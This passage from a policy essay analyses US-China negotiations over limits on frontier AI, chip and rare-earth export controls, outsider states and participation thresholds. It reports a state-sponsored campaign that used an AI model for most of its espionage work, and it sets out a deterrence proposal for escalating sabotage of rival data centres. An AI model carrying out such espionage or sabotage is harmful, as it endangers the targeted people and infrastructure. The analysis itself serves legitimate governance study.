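| Rule (invented figures) | Leader | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112 | 105 | 7 |
| Neither may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
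| Each stops where it is | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Both move at half speed | 106 | 99 | 7 |

A cap on the size of training runs works like the common ceiling in the second row. The leader stops at once, while the rival continues for seven months until it catches up. Stopping both where they stand preserves the lead, but the rival must give up hope of closing the gap. Under a half-speed rule, the rival would need 14 months instead of seven to cover the same distance, so this rule suits the leader better than it first appears. It would also be the hardest to check, because there is no agreed measure of how fast a country's AI is improving.

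The leading country has reason to accept a common ceiling only if its officials believe that the danger justifies losing its advantage. Trump's public remarks do not suggest that he believes this. At APEC, he called AI "almost completely good," with "some bad elements" that need watching. Others in Washington disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

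The steps the two governments have agreed on so far barely affect the American lead. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and argued that staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This outcome is roughly what one would expect if the leading state can refuse anything that would reduce its lead.

China has an obvious interest in slowing the United States, but it also has other reasons to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best chance of doing so. Cooperation on AI may partly be a way to keep him friendly. In that case, Beijing could value the talks even if they never produced a limit.

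### Would China cheat?

In a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue against any agreement. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else would help it, and because it intends to cheat. They write that a treaty would restrain only the United States, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not.

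Dodge and Hochberg support the prediction with history. They argue that China has kept the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and they compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and with what they consider an extremely poor Soviet record on arms control. They also think that inspectors could not detect violations of an AI treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software, cloud access and skilled workers for as long as possible.

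This argument is partly right. A common ceiling would help the state that is behind, as the example above shows, and states have an incentive to cheat whenever they can gain from it undetected. The Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to check because outsiders cannot see who approved an order inside a Chinese or American command post.

The claim about China's motives is weaker, because being behind does not always lead a state to favour arms control. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, and The New Indian Express gives this as a reason why China is less willing to accept nuclear limits. A state that is behind has reason to welcome a limit that lets it catch up, but also to resist one that preserves the gap. Dodge and Hochberg describe the Chinese proposals they discuss as concerning cooperation,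 technology sharing and governance frameworks. These would mostly spread the technology rather than cap its development.

There is also no direct evidence that China would break an AI agreement, because it has never been party to a binding one. Dodge and Hochberg point out that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a 2025 spying campaign against about thirty targets, roughly four of which were successfully breached. This is good evidence of hostile intent, but it does not show how China would behave under a treaty, because states spy on each other while complying with treaties. The Versailles example also fits their argument imperfectly. They write that the other parties knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so the problem was enforcement, which better inspection would not have solved.

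How easily violations can be detected depends largely on what a treaty limits. It is nearly impossible to see what a model is used for, but the chips and data centres needed to train a frontier model are much easier to find. Dodge and Hochberg say that these inputs cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own policy requires Washington to track them closely enough to keep them out of China. Their examples of smuggling and of Chinese access through cloud services show that this tracking has gaps, which already weaken export controls and would also weaken a treaty.

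How much cheating matters depends on the size of the American lead. If China began to cheat from seven months behind, then China, moving at its normal pace, would need at least seven months to overtake the United States, which gives Washington time to notice and resume its own work. But under a common ceiling China would soon catch up, and a later violation could put it ahead much faster, so the agreement would need better inspection over time. Beijing would worry about American cheating too, because the United States has about five times as much compute as China in the 2025 catalogue and would be better placed to gain from secret training. The point about American courts answers this worry for private companies but is less convincing for a classified government project.

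Denying China chips also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg estimate the "half-life" of Western control over key inputs at five to ten years, with the longer figure requiring stricter policies. The works they cite for this date from 2022 and 2024, so some of that time has passed. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this estimate and the argument about verification, under their editing, so readers should check the cited works before relying on the number. If the estimate is right, Washington can bargain from a stronger position now than after its control weakens. The article does not consider this argument for negotiating early.

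### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for a state that is behind to restrain the leader without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They share Katzke and Futerman's fear that a state building superintelligence may dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. They argue that rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a state expecting this will not try to race ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

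The attacks would grow more severe in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then covertly disrupt training runs, for instance through hackers or insiders. If this failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps known in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and be open enough about their projects that rivals do not mistake ordinary AI work for a bid for dominance.

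The threat can be put as a simple condition. Let L be what the rival expects to lose if the project succeeds, p the probability that an attack would stop it, and C the expected cost of retaliation. The rival will attack if

p × L > C

If the rival would lose 100 should the leader succeed, and an attack has a 40% chance of preventing that, the rival will attack as long as it expects to lose less than 40 from retaliation. If the leader spreads its training over many sites and the chance falls to 10%, the rival will attack only if it expects to lose less than 10. A credible threat of attack also reduces what the leader can expect to gain from going ahead alone, so it would give China, as the rival, better terms in any negotiation.

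Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that a rival would know when to act. A missile launch is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually, and no agreed line separates a dangerous project from a commercial one. In January 2025 the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had reportedly trained for under $6 million, surprised investors and cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in a day. A rival may miss an advance of this kind and attack too late, or may attack a harmless project because it fears being late.

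Sabotage might also delay the leader by only a few months. Developers keep copies of their models and can rebuild or move a training run, so a rival would have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give the leader more reason to protect its sites. The leader's advantage in AI may also improve its cyber defences, which would make p smallest when the rival is most afraid.

The most serious difficulty is the risk of war. Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation after a nuclear attack. Under this proposal, a state would strike first, in peacetime, at property inside a nuclear-armed country. China might decide that this was too dangerous, and then the threat would deter nobody. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, and that clear warnings are better than surprise. This is a fair reason to discuss the escalation steps, but it does not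 show that the threat would work. The proposal seems most useful as a backstop to an agreement, because inspections would give the rival better information and a treaty would define what counts as a violation.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has continued to warn about losing control. In an essay dated 22 November 2026, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

### China's proposed organisation

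China has also proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025 together with an action plan on global AI governance. Xi promoted the organisation at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, saying it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn. Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

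A new organisation would appeal to states with little AI of their own because it could give them access to technology. China would get to write the first draft of the organisation's rules, and could gain a credible alternative when it bargains in other forums. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as a way to spread American technology to China and its partners while delaying the leader in AI. They predict that Beijing would set the rules, but this would depend on who joined and how they voted.

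The organisation's status is uncertain. Dodge and Hochberg, whose article covers events up to June 2026, still wrote of what it would do "if it materializes". Xi reportedly appealed to Trump in Shenzhen for cooperation between their two countries. Even a fully working organisation could not limit frontier AI without American membership.

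## States that control chips and their inputs

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Companies in at least six countries supply designs, machines, materials and components that have few substitutes. Each of these is a chokepoint, meaning so few companies supply it that the states hosting them can cut others off. But a host state may not be free to decide who gets the supply, and a cut-off becomes less effective as the target finds other sources.

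### One chip, six countries

Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, depends on suppliers in several countries. Nvidia designs it in California, and most of the world's advanced chip-design software comes from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the silicon before each exposure, and of the machines that apply it. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korea, sit beside the processor and feed it data.

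China's strongest position is in raw materials. Some of the 17 rare-earth metals go into the powerful magnets used in precision machinery, electric cars and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90 per cent. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives about 70 per cent, which is closer to common estimates of China's share of mining. China is also the main producer of gallium and germanium, which are used in some semiconductors.

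| Step | Host state | Position of its suppliers | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | Nvidia leads in AI chips | Huawei and other Chinese designers, with weaker chips |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML is the only supplier | Older machines that need more steps per chip |
| Photoresist and coating machines | Japan | Dominant | A few smaller suppliers elsewhere |
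| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips | Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it | Micron, an American company |
| Rare-earth refining | China | More than 90 per cent | Small refineries in Malaysia, the United States and elsewhere |

### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why such positions arise and when a state can use them. Economic networks tend to grow unequally because new users join the hubs that already have the most connections. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can cut adversaries off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

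A state that hosts a hub can use it against other countries only if it also has laws and agencies that can give its companies orders. Farrell and Newman compare bank messaging with the internet. The United States and its allies could force SWIFT, the main messaging service for international payments, to exclude a country's banks. The United States also hosts most of the internet's big companies and collected huge amounts of intelligence through them, but it had no law that would make those companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no such hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for one state to control the supply.

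China's rare-earth policy fits this account. China dominated refining for years, but according to Global Rift it did not claim control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths until October 2025. The United States had long claimed similar powers over semiconductors.

### Why the host state often does not decide

American power over chips rests mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so a chip can fall under US law without entering the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that when the US Commerce Department rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the rule's version for advanced computing.

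Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast, hosts the factory that makes the H200 chip, but Washington set the terms for its sale to China. It required H200s bound for China to pass through the United States first, where laboratories tested them and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

The Netherlands and Japan have kept more formal control, mostly by adopting limits that Washington wanted. ASML's EUV machines depend on light sources from its plant in San Diego, and under American pressure the Dutch government never allowed the company to ship an EUV machine to China. After the United States restricted sales of American chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, American manufacturers risked losing orders to Dutch and Japanese rivals, so Washington pressed both governments to follow. The three reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect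 that July, and the Dutch controls took effect in September.

In October 2023 Washington also claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption was part of what Washington gave in return for Dutch and Japanese consent, which clearly had some value because without it Washington would have had to enforce its rules against the companies of two allies.

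The November 2026 rule extends American authority into other countries' data centres. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they seemed free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips. A supplier now needs a US licence to send covered chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such customers.

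Some of the affected states are close partners of the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, so factories need a licence to ship those designers' advanced chips unless Washington has already approved the designer. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for a few preapproved buyers.

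### The H200 and the limits of an offer

The US chip controls on China that began in October 2022 were meant to slow China's military and AI developers. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed them by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He had met Xi Jinping that autumn, and Nvidia had lobbied for months. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms published in January. Officials would review each application, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, and the sales could not reduce the capacity available to those customers.

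On paper, this was a large concession. Washington had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China by May, including chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Eastland and Ford report that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000. But the records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

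Beijing was a large part of the reason, because it restricted H200 imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. By November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related products to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

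None of these reports describes a Chinese concession on AI in return for the H200. The offer may have helped preserve the trade truce, but the only clear payment was the tariff. China's refusal to take most of the chips shows that it valued them less as a reward than the sales' critics in Washington assumed. Chinese developers wanted more computing power, but their government gave more weight to ending its dependence on a supplier that could stop selling.

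### China's rare-earth controls

China used its own chokepoint, the supply of critical minerals, in stages. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October 2025 it added controls on five more elements and some processing technology and battery materials, and claimed authority over foreign-made products.

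Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban for a year, and according to the White House it agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The United States agreed not to impose certain tariffs, including an extra 100 per cent tariff due to start in November. It also suspended for a year a September 2025 rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list.

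Only part of this was a gain for China. Trump had threatened the 100 per cent tariff in response to the October controls, so withdrawing it returned China roughly to where it had been before. The blacklist rule predated those controls, and its suspension is the best evidence that China gained something new from its mineral controls. The suspension was a concession on technology exports, where Washington is usually most reluctant to bargain.

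China also kept much of its control. Its April 2025 licence requirements for the seven elements stayed in force, including those for dysprosium and terbium, which are needed to make strong magnets. In September 2026, almost a year after Busan, the White House was still working with China on "ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", CBS News reported. A licensing system lets a government slow deliveries without announcing a ban, which makes it hard for the other side to prove a breach. Limits on AI that depended on national licensing would have the same weakness.

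The two governments have since extended the truce for only two months at a time. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced its new chip rule, Beijing called it economic coercion and promised to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A week later, Beijing extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, the Natixis economist, had told The Straits Times that reimposing the rare-earth controls would end the truce. China seems to gain more from threatening to reimpose the controls than from doing so. But the threat did not prevent the November chip rule, and Washington has since announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

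### How leverage wears out

A cut-off hurts only after the target has used up its reserves and before it finds another supply. A hypothetical country with six months of stock that needs 24 months to build a replacement industry would face 18 months of shortage. If an earlier scare had led it to double its stock to 12 months and start building, so that the replacement was 15 months away, the shortage would last three months.

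China and the United States have both tried to protect themselves against supply restrictions by stockpiling or seeking other suppliers. Chinese companies bought large amounts of South Korean high-bandwidth memory in 2024, before the United States restricted it that December. Farrell and Newman write that when Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip-makers altogether. American officials now urge other large economies to find minerals outside China. But changing suppliers can be slow. After China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, but a decade later it still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

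Cutting off minerals also works faster than cutting off chips. A factory that runs out of magnets stops, while a data centre that cannot buy new chips keeps running its existing ones for years. Chip controls therefore slow the growth of a country's computing power but do little to reduce what it already has. Rented computing power is the exception, because the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access in a day.

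Smuggling reduces the harm a cut-off does to its target. The November rule lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips might reach China illegally. Minerals also get past export bans. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after China's 2024 ban, probably because traders rerouted Chinese metal through those countries. A target that can already get part of the supply illegally will also concede less in return for legal access.

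Cutting off supply also hurts the state that does it. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could take between $44 billion and $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that other customers were waiting for chips, so total sales would not suffer. If she is right, the threat to cut off Chinese customers is cheap to carry out, and therefore credible, while AI chips remain scarce. China earns little from rare-earth exports, so its main risk is retaliation.

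### Could it win an AI agreement?

Neither government appears to have used these controls to demand limits on AI. China traded its minerals for relief from tariffs and technology controls. The United States tightened its chip rule just before the Shenzhen talks, but the two presidents still discussed military AI. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be. Linking the controls to AI limits would not be hard to organise, because Bessent's Treasury also helped write the chip rule.

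The United States already withholds its best chips from China for security reasons, so it has few further restrictions to threaten and would have to offer chips instead. That would give China more of the computing power that a limit on frontier AI is supposed to restrain. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would object, and after the changes of the past year, Beijing has reason to doubt that any offer would last.

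Rented computing power would suit an agreement better than exported chips. Washington could license Chinese access to data centres in third countries and withdraw it if China broke the terms, but it cannot take back chips once they are sold. Under the November rule, exporters are also expected to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers. These records could help to show who was using enough computing power to train a frontier model, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. China might still refuse rented access, as it refused most of the H200s, because renting would leave it even more dependent.

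China is unlikely to win much more on AI by threatening to withhold minerals. A threat that persuades Washington to postpone a tariff may not persuade it to slow its leading AI companies, since Trump regards the American lead as a reason to share nothing. The longer China kept up the pressure, the more the United States and its allies would spend on building their own refineries.

Chip supply gives more leverage over states that have no comparable chokepoint of their own. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that Washington may impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, information that inspectors of an AI treaty would want. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could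 make other countries' access to chips conditional on accepting the same limits.

This pressure has limits even against smaller states. In 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide. Farrell and Newman argue that the greatest danger to American control is that allies will come to see it as abuse and build alternatives, since they are the states best able to do so. Countries such as Malaysia are more likely to get an alternative from China. Once Chinese companies can export good AI chips in quantity, a government that Washington cuts off will be able to buy from them instead.

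## States that could defeat an agreement by staying out

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, other states could still make the limit pointless. An outside state has a de facto veto if someone could build the forbidden system on its territory and the members could not safely stop it.

A state outside the agreement may have developers with enough compute to exceed its limit, or enough skill to do so with less. If it doesn't, it may still host data centres for foreign companies, including those that leave a member state to escape the limit, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. The members could respond with sanctions, a cut in chip supplies or sabotage. The harshest of these are dangerous to use against a state that has a nuclear deterrent or an ally with one. A deterrent doesn't prevent sanctions, but a determined government can endure them. North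 Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has kept its weapons, although, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

Weapons alone are not enough, because a deterrent protects a forbidden project only if the state has one to protect.

### Which states pass the tests

The table applies these tests to seven cases. Public figures on compute are incomplete, so the table gives the largest known machine, programme or licence in each case rather than a national total. Most of the figures date from 2025 and have probably grown since. For comparison, the largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues catalogued in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 AI chips. The warhead numbers are rounded estimates for 2025.

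| State | Known compute | Leading developers | Hosting others' data centres | Nuclear warheads | De facto veto over a cap on the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,592 A100 chips in Yandex's largest machine (2021) | Sber, Yandex | Probably willing, but short of chips | More than 5,000 | Only with Chinese help |
| India | About 38,000 chips in a state programme, over many sites | Sarvam AI | Yes, and growing | 180 | Not yet |
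| France | 18,000 GB300 chips planned by Mistral | Mistral AI | Yes | 290 | Not yet |
| United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 chips in Isambard-AI | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | Yes | 225 | Not yet |
| Israel | 2,048 H100 chips in Nvidia's Israel-1 (2023) | AI21 Labs | On a small scale | 90, undeclared | No |
| North Korea | None known | None known | No | 50 | No |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | US licences for up to 35,000 GB300 chips each | G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Humain | Yes, as national policy | None | Only with chips from outside the agreement |

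On these figures, none of them could match the largest American training runs today. The Gulf states may be the first to do so because they have money, energy and a policy of hosting foreign companies. OpenAI and its partners are planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. But the Gulf states need American licences for the chips, and both rely on the United States for much of their defence. To defeat a limit that Washington supported, they would need another chip supplier and another protector.

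Russia has the strongest deterrent of the group, and its conduct in Geneva suggests that it is fairly comfortable being a holdout. Western sanctions have made chips scarce in Russia since 2022, but China could supply them, or could quietly move its own prohibited work to Russian territory. A Chinese signature would therefore provide less assurance if Russia stayed out.

India, France and the United Kingdom have skilled developers and growing data centres, and nobody would seriously threaten them with force, so the agreement's members would have to persuade them to join. France may not be hard to persuade, since its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called at the UN in September for an international framework to regulate AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

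North Korea's main asset is its hackers, whom the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Hackers this skilled might also steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A cap on training reduces this danger because models above the cap would not exist to be stolen.

### How the limit changes the list

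A cap on training limits the number of arithmetic operations in a run. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing the cap by this figure gives the number of H100s a state outside the agreement would need to reach the cap in 100 days. In the last column, one GB300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

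| Largest run the agreement allows | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Outsiders that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | None on known figures; the UAE if the Abu Dhabi site opens as planned |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | The UAE, Saudi Arabia and France once they install the chips above; India if it could pool its chips |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | Also the United Kingdom, and Israel in about 140 days |
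| 10²⁴ | 290 | Also Russia, and many universities and companies elsewhere |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A treaty that capped training at that level would need the consent of several states whose participation would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁷. A lower cap may be safer if everyone accepts it, but it also gives more governments a de facto veto.

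A ban on a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, is harder still. A state outside the agreement need not train a model from scratch if it can download one that nearly has the banned ability and train it a little further. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best openly released models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate of a seven-month lag for Chinese models also matters because most of the leading ones are open. Both estimates rest on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models that developers have tuned to the tests, and neither includes unreleased systems. The real lag may therefore be longer, but it is probably still well under two years.

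Hardware is a weak barrier too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year. By then almost any state, or a criminal group, could hold the banned capability, and there would be no way to recall the copies by treaty.

The members would have to act before a company releases a model. Few companies release open models near the frontier, and most of them are Chinese or American, so an agreement not to release open models above a given capability would again depend mainly on those two governments. France would matter more here than under a cap on training, because Mistral also releases open models.

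### How much compute must be inside

Some proposals would have a limit take effect only when enough of the world's compute is inside it. A simple model shows what "enough" means. Let R be the compute that the forbidden run needs, as a share of the world total when the agreement starts, and let f be the fraction of their compute that outsiders could devote to a single run. The members' restraint is safe if their share of world compute, s, satisfies

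s > 1 − R/f

If a prohibited training run needs 5 per cent of world compute, and states outside the agreement could pool half of their compute, then the agreement must cover at least 90 per cent of the world total. The United States and China together have about that much.

That margin would not last. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. A forbidden training run would therefore need less compute over time, and states outside the agreement may also be buying chips. The table shows the share of compute that members would need to hold at the start for the agreement to remain safe later.

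| Months after the start | Size of the forbidden run | Share needed inside if outsiders buy no more chips | Share needed if outsiders double their compute every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 36 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The eight-month figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 14 months. If no new chips were added outside the agreement, the share needed after two years would be 99.6 per cent at five months and 97 per cent at 14. Progress might also slow under an agreement, since companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to pay for research and might publish less of it. But a cap on compute does not by itself stop better methods from spreading.

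The total compute outside the agreement also matters less than how much of it any one state or alliance could combine. If ten states held 1 per cent each and did not cooperate, each could put only 0.5 per cent into one run. The agreement would hold for about 27 months if those states added no new chips, or 16 months if each doubled its compute every year. A participation clause would therefore work better if it set a maximum share for any single outsider or alliance, as well as a minimum for the members.

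Lowering the treaty's limit would not help against outsiders, who are not bound by it. Members could slow outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, or use the time to prepare for others catching up. They could also keep the right to leave. Finke imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

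Whether a four-month notice period is short enough depends on when members detect the outsider's project. Suppose the outsider spends four months building a data centre and three months training a model. A member that gives notice one month after construction starts can resume training after month five, two months before the outsider has its model. A member that gives notice only when the building is finished must wait until the end of month eight, a month after the outsider has its model. Even then, the outsider would only have reached the members' level, and the leading members could resume with far more compute. The greater danger is that a single large data centre would lead every member to give notice at once, which could end the agreement even if the outsider never trained the forbidden model.

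### What middle powers could threaten together

Under the same model, middle powers have some weight as a group. If they pooled half of the roughly 10 per cent of compute outside the United States and China, they would have just enough for the forbidden run in the example, although none could do it alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI more broadly: no middle power can match either country by itself, but together they can keep some technological independence.

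The largest joint appeal so far came from Norway and Finland on 21 September 2026. Leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and the UAE, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

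The appeal offers wider access to expertise and evaluation but threatens no penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it specifies no thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. India, Russia and Israel were also missing. Signing requires little of a state, which helps explain why one like the UAE, which wants to host frontier data centres, could do so.

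According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before deployment and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants, and want a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

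This threat is credible for modest demands. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it in these markets, and the tests would cost it 5. It would accept the tests even if half the coalition dropped out and the threatened loss fell to 15. But if the coalition demanded a pause in training that cost the developer 60, it would give up the markets instead. The EU already attaches conditions to the sale of general-purpose models, so part of the enforcement system exists. However, a rule about sales does not cover a company that uses its most dangerous model only inside its own laboratories. AI systems that help to build their successors can do much of that work before they are sold.

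Carrying out the threat would also hurt the coalition, whose businesses would lose the best models and whose governments might lose tools for defending against cyberattacks. Washington can also cut off access before the coalition acts. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls earlier in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), writes that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to deepen that dependence.

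*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes reducing the dependence through a "club" that would share the costs of developing frontier AI. Its suggested members are the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would start from a weak position, since the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and everyone else together released 13. The club would bet partly on new approaches that need less money, such as AI for robots. It would have to, because American technology giants were expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, according to *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, a February 2026 opinion article in Mint. If the club succeeded, it would have a much better outside option, but a limit on frontier AI would also need the consent of one more competitor.

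If Washington and Beijing decided that they wanted a limit, the middle powers could refuse to join until they received something in return, such as access to the strongest permitted models or a share in running the inspections. This would be an easier threat to carry out, because they would not have to give up anything they already use. The superpowers would have reason to meet their demands, because compute outside the agreement becomes more dangerous every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under American and Chinese leadership, already anticipates admitting states with "specific leverage over AI development" to its governing council. The superpowers could still try to divide the group by offering chips to states separately, and the first few to accept would weaken the position of the rest. The threat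 also does not help with the problem in 2026, which is getting the superpowers to negotiate.

### Britain's G20 plan

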